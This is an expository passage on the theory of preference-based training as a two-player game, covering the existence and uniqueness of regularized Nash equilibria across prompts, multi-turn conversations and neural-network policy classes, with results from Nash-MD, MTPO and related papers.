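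The sums cause no trouble either, because densities relative to the reference can replace them. In each update, the new density is proportional to

f_s(x)^(1 − τ/η) exp(P(x ≻ π_s)/η),

where π_s is the current policy, f_s its density and η controls the step size. Training starts at the reference, where the density is 1 everywhere. If τ is at most η, the ratio of the highest density to the lowest then never exceeds exp(1/τ), so every ideal update is well defined. A policy that the update leaves unchanged satisfies the equilibrium equation.

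Hu and colleagues also change the game by replacing the KL divergence between two distributions of final images, which is too hard to compute, with the divergence between whole denoising trajectories, which is at least as large. If players could choose any distribution over trajectories, this replacement would not affect the outcome. The judge evaluates only the final image, so the equilibrium density would depend only on that image, and the two divergences would be equal.

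However, all the models in the paper draw their starting noise from the same fixed distribution, so a player can change which images follow from a given starting noise but cannot make promising starting noises more common. The permitted policies still form a convex set, and the same proof gives exactly one equilibrium. Its density is still exp(r(x)/τ)/Z, but Z now depends on the starting noise. The distribution of images can therefore differ from the equilibrium of the original game, unless Z is the same for every starting noise.

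The training loss departs further from the theory. It is a logistic loss that decreases as the model makes the preferred image in each pair more likely relative to the other. If the scoring models all agree on a single ranking, an unrestricted policy can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by increasing this relative likelihood without limit. The loss then has no minimum, even though the game has an equilibrium.

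Hu and colleagues report an average win rate of 78.5 per cent against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts from the Pick-a-Pic dataset, compared with 74.8 per cent for an online version of direct preference optimization. The win rate is averaged over the same five scoring models used to select the training pairs, so it estimates P(π ≻ μ) for the game the model was trained on. It does not test for equilibrium, which would require searching for opponents that beat the trained model.

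They also varied τ/η, which sets the balance between each update's pull towards the reference and its pull towards the previous policy. A ratio of 1/2 gave the best overall results, with a mean score of 0.89 from the scoring model ImageReward, compared with 0.69 for a ratio of 1. At a ratio of 0, the update no longer includes the reference, so the limit on the density disappears. In a game where the higher-ranked image always wins, ideal updates would then keep concentrating the policy at the top of the ranking without reaching an equilibrium.

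## Policies that depend on the prompt or on earlier turns

The proofs so far fix a single prompt, but a language model has to answer many. Munos and colleagues therefore draw the prompt from a distribution ρ, show it to both players and average the payoff:

V(π, π') = Σ ρ(x) V_x(π, π'),

where the sum runs over all prompts and V_x is the regularized payoff at prompt x. Preferences and reference probabilities can differ from prompt to prompt. In a conversation, the policy also depends on earlier turns, and each response affects the situations that the model faces later. Both kinds of game still have an equilibrium, and the KL penalty still makes it unique, except in situations that never arise.

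### One game per prompt

If a player can choose its answers to each prompt separately, the game splits into one game per prompt. A pair of policies is then an equilibrium of the whole game exactly when it is an equilibrium at every prompt to which ρ gives positive probability. Neural networks do not meet this condition, because all prompts share the same parameters.

If neither player can gain at any prompt, neither can gain on average. Conversely, if a player can gain g > 0 at a prompt x with ρ(x) > 0, it can raise its average payoff by ρ(x)g by changing only its answers to x.

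Each prompt has exactly one equilibrium by the earlier proofs, and together these form the equilibrium of the whole game. The distribution ρ affects only which prompts have positive probability, so the target policy is the same whether 10 or 90 per cent of the training prompts are about programming. The prompts can be treated separately because the divergence penalty has a fixed coefficient. If trainers instead capped the average divergence, the prompts would be linked, because a player could diverge less on one prompt in order to diverge more on another.

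For example, suppose there are two prompts, A and B, and ρ always selects A. At A, the players face the earlier 70 per cent example with τ = 0.5, so every equilibrium policy answers A with probabilities (0.599, 0.401). Answers to B don't affect any payoff, so a policy that answers B well and a policy that answers it with random characters can both be equilibrium policies. The game therefore has infinitely many equilibria, but it would have only one if ρ selected B with a probability of one in a million.

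This is why Munos and colleagues assume that ρ gives every prompt positive probability. Their uniqueness proof ends with KL divergences averaged over ρ, and these averages can be zero even if two policies differ at a prompt of probability zero. They make the assumption "without loss of generality", which is correct for the game because removing B from the list of prompts changes no payoff. The assumption matters more for a deployed model, because users can send prompts that ρ never produces.

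Rare prompts cause a milder version of the same problem. If an algorithm brings the average divergence from the equilibrium down to 0.01, the divergence at a prompt with probability 0.001 can still be as large as 10. The exact form of Nash-MD avoids this because it updates each prompt separately with a step that does not depend on ρ, so its convergence rate holds at every prompt.

### Without the penalty

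The unpenalized game splits in the same way, so its set of equilibrium policies is the product of the sets of maximal lotteries at each prompt. If even one prompt has more than one maximal lottery, the whole game has infinitely many equilibria.

A game with many prompts can be likely to have several equilibria even if each prompt rarely has several maximal lotteries. Suppose each prompt has a one in a thousand chance of having several, independently of the others. The probability that the whole game has only one equilibrium is then 37 per cent with 1,000 prompts and about 0.005 per cent with 10,000. If the margins come from a continuous distribution, however, the probability of several maximal lotteries is zero at each prompt, so the probability that this happens anywhere in a countable set of prompts is also zero.

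An equilibrium policy's choice at one prompt doesn't constrain its choice at another. In the earlier example, people are evenly split on whether the model should answer a sensitive question or refuse. If two wordings of that question count as two prompts, an unpenalized equilibrium policy may always answer one and always refuse the other. If answering and refusing are the only two responses, the penalized equilibrium policy equals the reference policy at both prompts, so it treats the wordings differently only if the reference policy does.

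### A continuum of prompts

Prompts can also form a continuum, for instance if users submit images. Each prompt may then have probability zero, so a player can change its answers to any one prompt without affecting either player's payoff. Under the decomposition, a pair of policies is now an equilibrium exactly when it is an equilibrium at almost every prompt, meaning at all prompts outside some set of probability zero. Any two regularized equilibria agree at almost every prompt.

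A policy must also vary measurably with the prompt, because otherwise its average payoff may not exist. Picking an equilibrium separately at each prompt does not guarantee measurability. Suppose that at every prompt, responses a and b tie, a beats c with probability 0.9, and b beats c with probability 0.6. Let a policy answer a on a non-measurable set of prompts (one too irregular to have a probability) and b on the rest. The policy uses a maximal lottery at every prompt, but its average win rate against a player who always answers c is undefined.

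With the penalty, each prompt has a unique equilibrium, so there is no need to select one, and the equilibrium varies measurably with the prompt. If Nash-MD starts from μ, each iterate is given by an explicit formula in the preferences, the reference policy and the previous iterate, so it is also measurable in the prompt. The iterates converge to the equilibrium at every prompt, and a pointwise limit of measurable functions is measurable.

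Kang proves the same result without an algorithm, for finitely many responses. The proof uses a countable list containing distributions arbitrarily close to every distribution over the responses. For each n, it takes the first distribution on the list that the best-response map moves by less than 1/n. Its position on the list varies measurably with the prompt, and as n grows, the chosen distributions converge to the map's only fixed point. If the map had several fixed points, the chosen distributions might keep moving between them and not converge.

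An unpenalized game with finitely many responses also has a measurable equilibrium. If the reference is uniform and τ goes to zero through the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the regularized equilibria at each prompt converge to the maximal lottery with the greatest entropy. This limit is measurable because each regularized equilibrium is measurable. In the related problem of picking a highest-scoring response at each prompt, Kang assumes that a measurable choice exists when the response space is general, and breaks ties by a fixed ordering when it is finite.

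### Conversations

Shani and colleagues extend the game to conversations with H turns. At each turn, the model sees a state x, usually the whole dialogue so far, and gives a response y. The user's reply then determines the next state, whose distribution depends on x and y. The two players hold separate conversations that start from the same prompt, and a judge compares them once they are finished.

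Each player's penalty is τ times the KL divergence between its policy's distribution over whole conversations and μ's. The probability of a conversation is the product of the model's probabilities and the user's. The user's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio, so the divergence equals the expected sum of the divergences at the states the player visits.

A trainer might instead treat each partial dialogue as a separate prompt and ask the judge to compare two possible next responses. Each of these games would have a unique equilibrium, but combining the equilibria would not solve the original game, because the value of a response depends on what follows. For example, a clarifying question may look worse than an immediate answer until the user replies.

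Shani and colleagues trained language models to teach a simulated student. They trained one model with Nash-MD on preferences between single responses, and another with their own algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), on preferences between whole conversations. A language-model judge preferred the MTPO model's conversations 72 per cent of the time. The judge still preferred them 70 per cent of the time when the preferences between single responses came from continuing each conversation to its end and comparing the results. They suggest that one likely reason is that such preferences become outdated as the policy changes during training. The models were small and no humans took part, so the test supports judging whole conversations in this setting but does not show how large the advantage would be with real students.

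### Mixing two conversation policies

The existence proof needs an extra step for conversations, because the payoff is not concave in the turn-by-turn policy. Suppose a model can answer at once or ask a question first, and after asking, it can use or ignore the user's reply. The opponent always answers at once. The model's conversation beats the opponent's with probability 0.9 if it uses the reply and 0.1 if it ignores it. In the table, the reference policy is uniform at both turns, and the payoff leaves out the opponent's penalty.

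| Policy | Probability of asking | Probability of using the reply | Win rate | Payoff at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.431 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.431 |
| Average of the two at each turn | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.393 |
| Mixture by reach probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

The turn-by-turn average has a lower payoff than either of the policies it combines, so the payoff is not even quasi-concave. The first policy would ignore any reply, but this doesn't lower its payoff because it never asks a question. The average sometimes asks a question and then ignores the reply, as the first policy would.

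Shani and colleagues solve this by weighting each policy by its probability of reaching the state. If policies π₁ and π₂ reach state x with probabilities d₁(x) and d₂(x), the mixture with weight c on π₁ is

π_c(y | x) = [c d₁(x) π₁(y | x) + (1 − c) d₂(x) π₂(y | x)] / [c d₁(x) + (1 − c) d₂(x)].

If neither policy reaches x, the mixture can be defined arbitrarily there. The mixture has the same effect as choosing π₁ with probability c and π₂ otherwise before the conversation starts, then following the chosen policy to the end. In the example, only the second policy reaches the state after a question, so the mixture matches that policy there.

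By induction on the turns, the mixture reaches each state x with probability c d₁(x) + (1 − c) d₂(x). Finished conversations are also states, so the mixture's win rate against any opponent is the weighted average of the two win rates. Its penalty is at most the weighted average of the two penalties, because the KL divergence at each state is convex. Its payoff against any opponent is therefore at least the weighted average of the two payoffs.

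A payoff with this property for both players is called concave–convexlike. For such payoffs, another theorem in Sion's 1958 paper shows that the max-min equals the min-max under the same compactness and continuity conditions as before. The symmetry argument from the single-prompt game then completes the proof.

### Uniqueness in conversations

The uniqueness proof by Shani and colleagues relies on MTPO, which makes the following update at every state:

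π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(ητ) π_t(y | x)^(1−ητ) exp(ηQ_t(x, y)).

Here η is the step size, and Q_t(x, y) is the expected payoff from giving response y in state x and then following π_t. This payoff is the probability of winning minus the expected penalties from that turn onwards. The opponent also uses π_t, but its conversation starts from the first turn rather than from x, because the equilibrium policy has to do well even against opponents that never reach x.

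A policy that the update leaves unchanged satisfies the familiar exponential formula, with Q in place of the win rate:

π*(y | x) = μ(y | x) exp(Q*(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

In the two-turn example, suppose that a conversation that uses the reply also beats one that ignores it with probability 0.9. At τ = 0.5, both players in equilibrium ask a question about 57 per cent of the time. When they ask, they use the reply about 76 per cent of the time. The expected payoff is 0.519 for asking, including the risk of ignoring the reply and the penalty at the second turn, and 0.383 for answering at once.

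The convergence proof follows the one for Nash-MD, except that Shani and colleagues bound the change in divergence from an equilibrium policy π* separately at each state, then average over the states π* visits. The terms involving Q then add up to V(π_t, π_t) − V(π*, π_t), which is never positive.

As with Nash-MD, the same sequence of policies converges to every equilibrium policy, so any two equilibrium policies must be equal at every state where the proof establishes convergence.

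The equilibrium policy is unique only in reachable states, because the divergence weights each state by the probability that π* reaches it. By the exponential formula, π* and μ give positive probability to the same responses, so every equilibrium policy reaches the same states as μ. In other states, such as a dialogue that already contains a model remark with zero probability under μ, the policy can be arbitrary, just as it can for prompts with zero probability under ρ.

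The mixture formula gives a shorter proof of uniqueness that needs no algorithm. As in the single-prompt game, any two equilibrium policies are best responses to the same opponent. Suppose they differ at some reachable state, and pick such a state from the earliest turn where they differ. They agree at all earlier turns, so both reach this state with the same positive probability. Their equal mixture has their average win rate but a smaller penalty than their average, because the KL divergence at this state is strictly convex. The mixture would therefore score higher than either best response, which is impossible.

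The convergence bound for MTPO is too weak to be of much practical use. After t updates, the divergence from the equilibrium is at most 32H/(t + 1) times the larger of 1/τ² and H² log²(1/m), where m is the smallest positive probability that μ gives to a response in any state. With ten turns (H = 10), τ = 0.1 and m = 8⁻³⁰, the bound guarantees a divergence of at most 1 nat only after about 125 million updates.

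The theory also covers a single response written token by token, if each token counts as a turn and no user intervenes. The token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses, so the equilibrium is the same as when the model chooses the whole response at once. However, the algorithms can differ. Nash-MD's geometric mixture over whole responses is impractical to sample from, so Munos and colleagues mix the current policy and the reference at each token instead. This gives a different policy, and they leave the difference for future work. A variant of MTPO mixes the policies at every state. When each token is a turn, its convergence proof therefore covers a token-by-token mixture, provided the algorithm computes Q for every token.

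### Players who share a state

In a zero-sum Markov game, both players act at the same time in a shared state, and their actions together determine the probabilities of the next state. Two models debating each other could play such a game, whereas the players in Shani and colleagues' game do not interact. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting with a reward at each step and a KL penalty for both players at each state.

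The equilibrium can be found by working backwards from the last step. There, each state is an ordinary one-step game, and the KL penalty ensures that it has exactly one equilibrium. Adding the values of these games to the rewards of the previous step produces another set of one-step games, and the process repeats back to the first step. The players may have different roles, so their equilibrium policies may differ and the value need not be 1/2.

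Chen, Zhang and colleagues require the players to be in equilibrium at every state and step, including states the players never reach, so their equilibrium is unique everywhere. Shani and colleagues require only that neither player can gain by changing its policy for the conversation as a whole, which does not constrain the policies at unreachable states.

Working backwards does not solve the game with separate conversations, because a player does not know what state its opponent is in. If the players could see each other's dialogues, the two dialogues would form a shared state and the method would work. But the resulting policy would depend on the opponent's dialogue, and a deployed model talking to a user has no opponent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest using their framework for multi-turn interactions with users, but leave games with hidden information to future work.

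Their main theorem, about learning the equilibrium from recorded games, has a condition that is too strict. In the notation used here, it requires 4H²(1/τ + log(1/m)) ≤ 1, where m is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. Even with one step, m would have to be above 0.77. But a reference policy that uses two or more actions in a state gives at least one of them probability at most 1/2. So the theorem as stated covers only reference policies that never randomize, and the KL penalty forces players to copy those policies. The uniqueness argument does not use this condition.

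Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, prove uniqueness for games that continue indefinitely and give later rewards less weight. Their entropy penalty is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference. As in the conversation game, the payoff is generally not concave in a player's policy. They assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, which serves the same purpose as Munos and colleagues' assumption that ρ gives every prompt positive probability. They also show that a player who doesn't play its best response loses at least τρ_min/(2 log 2) times the squared distance between its policy and the best response, where ρ_min is the probability of the least likely starting state. This lower bound approaches zero as ρ_min does.

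## Policies computed by a neural network

The existence and uniqueness proofs assume that a player can choose any probabilities at every prompt. A neural network computes all its probabilities from the same weights, so a change that improves its answers to one prompt can alter its answers to others, and it cannot represent some policies. Let S be the set of policies that a given network can represent, and suppose that both players must choose from S.

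If S contains the unrestricted equilibrium policy π_τ, then (π_τ, π_τ) is the only equilibrium in S, whatever the shape of S. It is still an equilibrium because restricting the players to S only removes policies they could switch to. It is unique because each player gets 1/2 in any equilibrium, since either could copy its opponent. By the deviation identity, π_τ gets 1/2 + τKL(π'||π_τ) against an opponent π', so a player facing any policy other than π_τ could get more than 1/2 by switching to π_τ.

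If a network can only represent a policy close to π_τ, that policy is an approximate equilibrium. When its divergence from π_τ is k, the deviation identity and Pinsker's inequality show that a player can gain at most k(τ + 1/(4τ)) by switching away from it while the opponent keeps using it. For k = 0.001, this bound is about 0.003 at τ = 0.1 and 0.031 at τ = 0.008.

### Convex restrictions

If S leaves out π_τ but is convex and compact, the game still has exactly one equilibrium, though it may be very different from π_τ. Sion's theorem still applies, and so does the midpoint proof of uniqueness, because the midpoint of any two policies in S is also in S.

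In an example from Munos and colleagues, y₂ beats y₁ with probability 9/10 and y₃ with probability 9/11, and y₃ beats y₁ with probability 2/3. Without a penalty, the only equilibrium policy is to answer y₂ every time. If policies must satisfy π(y₁) = 2π(y₂), every permitted policy is a mixture of the policy (2/3, 1/3, 0) and always answering y₃. Always answering y₃ beats (2/3, 1/3, 0) with probability 50/99, so it becomes the equilibrium policy, even though y₃ loses to y₂ with probability 9/11.

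The restriction also causes the game and reward maximization to have different solutions. A Bradley–Terry model with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2 reproduces these preferences exactly. Without the restriction, both methods give y₂. Under the restriction, (2/3, 1/3, 0) has the highest average score, at 0.73 compared with 0.69 for y₃.

The restriction still changes the equilibrium when there is a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, y₂ has probability 0.94 in the unrestricted equilibrium and 0.21 in the restricted one.

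Convex restrictions can also make the equilibrium policy at one prompt depend on preferences at another. Suppose a network must give the same response probabilities for prompts A and B, perhaps because they differ only in text beyond its context window. At A, 70 per cent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and at B, 60 per cent prefer y₂ to y₁. With a uniform reference at both prompts, the equilibrium favours y₁ if A makes up more than a third of the training prompts and y₂ if it makes up less. The prompt distribution ρ has no such effect when players can choose the probabilities for each prompt separately.

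### Non-convex sets

The policies a network can represent usually do not form a convex set, so the game may have no equilibrium even with the penalty. One example is the three-response cycle with a uniform μ, where players may use only policies whose KL divergence from μ equals a fixed positive number. Every permitted policy then incurs the same penalty, so only the win rate matters. The uniform mixture is not permitted because its divergence is zero.

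Take any permitted policy, with probabilities a, b and c, and give each response the probability that the policy gave to the response it beats. The new policy has the same three probabilities in different places, so it has the same divergence. It beats the original with probability

1/2 + [(a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)²]/12.

For example, (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) beats (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with probability 0.512. Every permitted policy therefore loses to another permitted policy. In an equilibrium both players would get a payoff of 1/2, but either could get more by switching, so there is no equilibrium for any τ.

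A network's design could cause this problem. Networks compute probabilities by exponentiating numbers called logits and scaling the results to add up to 1. If a network always normalized its three logits to a mean of zero and a fixed positive spread, it could never produce the uniform mixture, and the same rearrangement of probabilities would beat every policy it could produce.

Similar failures occur in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator tries to distinguish it from real data. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that several such games have no equilibrium when no permitted generator can reproduce the real data. It adds that other such games do have one. Likewise, an equilibrium may still exist when the ideal policy is excluded, but it is no longer guaranteed.

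Convexity is not strictly necessary either. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) cites an existence proof based on contractible sets, which are sets that can be shrunk continuously to a point within themselves. In the cycle, the policies at a small fixed divergence form a closed loop around the uniform mixture, and a loop is not contractible.

### Randomizing over networks

Players can restore convexity by drawing a network at random before each comparison. A player's responses then follow the average of the networks' policies, and the set of all such averages is convex. In the cycle, a player who draws (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) equally often plays the uniform mixture, which no policy beats.

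Two papers use this idea to prove that equilibria exist. *DUEL* (2026) trains a Challenger and a Solver against each other on images, and *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) covers any number of players. Both assume that the weights come from a compact set and that payoffs vary continuously with them, and then apply Glicksberg's theorem. The proof in *DUEL* also states that the max-min equals the min-max for single networks. Glicksberg's theorem gives this equality only for random draws of networks, and it is false for single policies in the cycle above.

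*Parametric Open Source Games* also proves that an equilibrium exists in which no player draws its weights at random, provided that the permitted weights form a convex set and each player's payoff is quasi-concave in its own weights. The KL penalty does not guarantee this quasi-concavity. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out that the penalty makes a payoff concave in the policy, which does not make it concave in the weights.

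Whether random draws also give uniqueness depends on how the trainer computes the penalty. If the trainer computes it from the averaged policy, there is exactly one equilibrium policy, though different groups of networks may average to it. If the trainer instead computes it separately for each network, the expected penalty is linear in the drawing probabilities and the game is no longer strictly convex. For instance, if each network always gives one fixed response and μ is uniform, all networks have the same penalty. The penalty then has no effect and every maximal lottery is an equilibrium, so the four-response game without ties would again have infinitely many equilibria.

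Drawing language models at random takes a lot of memory and computation. A player has to store every network it might draw. It runs only one of them to produce a response, but it needs the response's probability under all of them to calculate the divergence of the averaged policy. Zhou and colleagues consider it prohibitive to store and run all past versions of a language model, and Munos and colleagues present not needing them as one of Nash-MD's main advantages.

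Martin and Sandholm instead use a single network that takes random noise as an extra input, so different noise can produce different behaviour. In their experiments on auctions and other games with continuous actions, performance depended heavily on the number of noise inputs. The set of policies that one such network can represent need not be convex either.

### Local equilibria and convergence

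Someone training a single network can accept a local equilibrium, where no small change to the weights improves a player's payoff. According to *Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (2018), GAN researchers adopted local equilibria because the players in their games choose from all possible network weights.

A weak kind of local equilibrium, called a symmetric first-order equilibrium, always exists if both players use the same network, the permitted weights form a compact convex set and the payoff is smooth. At such an equilibrium, neither player can gain, to first order, by moving the weights in a permitted direction. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proves this by applying Brouwer's theorem to a map that moves the weights one step along the gradient of the payoff against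 an identical opponent, then returns them to the nearest permitted point. Any fixed point of this map is a symmetric first-order equilibrium.

A symmetric first-order equilibrium may be far from a true equilibrium. In the cycle, each policy on the loop has an angle from 0 to 360 degrees and beats those less than 180 degrees behind it, so the gradient against an identical opponent always points towards larger angles. The only symmetric first-order equilibrium is therefore at 360 degrees, where the permitted range ends, but a player there could win by jumping to 120 degrees.

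Finding these points can also be very hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a symmetric one is PPAD-complete, even for quadratic payoffs. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general finite game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) proves that finding local min-max points is also PPAD-hard, even when neither player's choice restricts the other's options. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) proves that no method can find a first-order point of a general smooth game with only polynomially many queries.

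These results concern the worst case over broad classes of payoffs. Preference games have more structure, because the regularized payoff is concave in one policy and convex in the other. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) use this kind of structure, which they call hidden convexity. The players they study are two-layer networks with smooth activation functions and random initial weights, which take turns making gradient updates. If the networks are wide enough and the underlying game is strongly convex in one network's output and strongly concave in the other's, training reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The required width grows with n³/d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples with 1,000 inputs each would need a billion hidden units.

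The convergence result by Tiapkin and colleagues is closer to preference training, but it rules out bad local equilibria by assumption. A policy's shortfall here is the difference between 1/2 and its worst-case regularized payoff. Tiapkin and colleagues assume that the squared length of the gradient, plus an error term, is at least 2m times the shortfall for some constant m > 0. The gradient can then vanish only where the shortfall is small. The error term reflects how well the network can approximate the functions it needs, and the guarantee on the final shortfall includes a multiple of this error divided by m. They state that they cannot guarantee global convergence without further structure of this sort.

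Other guarantees do not cover policies computed by neural networks. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes a finite set of policies, which is not convex if it has more than one member. *NashPG* proves that an idealized method converges but gives no guarantee for the practical version, which stops each inner optimization early and replaces the original divergence with one that is easier to compute.

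### One policy, many sets of weights

The equilibrium policy is unique, but different weights can produce it. For example, adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Zhou and colleagues therefore set this constant to zero when they write the equilibrium as an equation for the logits. Tiapkin and colleagues instead measure distances between log probabilities in a way that ignores constants.

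Even with the constant fixed, the weights are not unique, because swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged. Two runs can therefore reach the same policy with very different weights, and averaging those weights can produce a very different policy. For example, suppose a network with input x computes the logit tanh(x) − tanh(−x) = 2 tanh(x) from two hidden units, the first with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and the second with both weights equal to −1. Swapping the units gives the same logit, but averaging the weights of the two versions makes every weight zero, so the logit is always zero.

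Nash-EMA, a second method from Munos and colleagues, averages past weights to approximate the average of past policies, which takes less computation. They note that the two are not guaranteed to be the same, and suggest that this approximation may be part of the reason the Nash-EMA models lost to the better Nash-MD models in their experiment.

### The summarization experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the game on summaries of Reddit posts. They used T5X-L models, small by current standards, as policies and first trained them on human-written summaries. A larger T5X-XL model, trained on 92,820 human comparisons, computed the preferences. The game-based runs used τ = 0.008. The first Nash-MD model played against a mixture that gave the reference policy a weight of β = 0.125. A separate judge, PaLM 2 Large, rated this Nash-MD model's summaries above those of a reward-trained baseline 59.8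 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

The baseline used a different preference signal and a different penalty weight (0.05), and Munos and colleagues say they did not intend to show that one method is better. The result shows that training on the game can produce a strong summarizer. None of the other 13 models in the comparison beat the first Nash-MD model, but none had been trained specifically to beat it. An equilibrium policy would also have to avoid losing to opponents trained that way.

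There is also a theoretical reason to expect that this model was not at the equilibrium. With β fixed above zero, training can settle only at a policy that is a best response to its own mixture with the reference policy, whereas π_τ is a best response to itself. Munos and colleagues suggest shrinking β towards zero as future work. With β = 0, the method becomes plain self-play, for which π_τ is the right stopping point, but the self-play model does not seem to have reached it. No policy can score above 0.5 against π_τ on the regularized preference used in training, and the first Nash-MD model scored 0.547 against the self-play model, with a margin of error of at most 0.032.

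The comparisons do not show whether separate runs reach the same policy, because each model used a different method or setting. Tiapkin and colleagues provide the closest recent evidence with a synthetic game that they ran with 25 random seeds. They measured the shortfall, and a policy with shortfall s has a divergence of at most s/τ from π_τ, so runs with small enough shortfalls must have similar policies. Their Gemma experiment compared different methods, and its margins of error, at most 1.7 points, measure uncertainty in the win rates, not variation between repeated runs.

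A trainer could check whether two runs reached the same policy by using sampled responses to estimate the KL divergence between their policies. This works however much the runs' weights differ. Win rates alone are not enough, because two different policies can tie.
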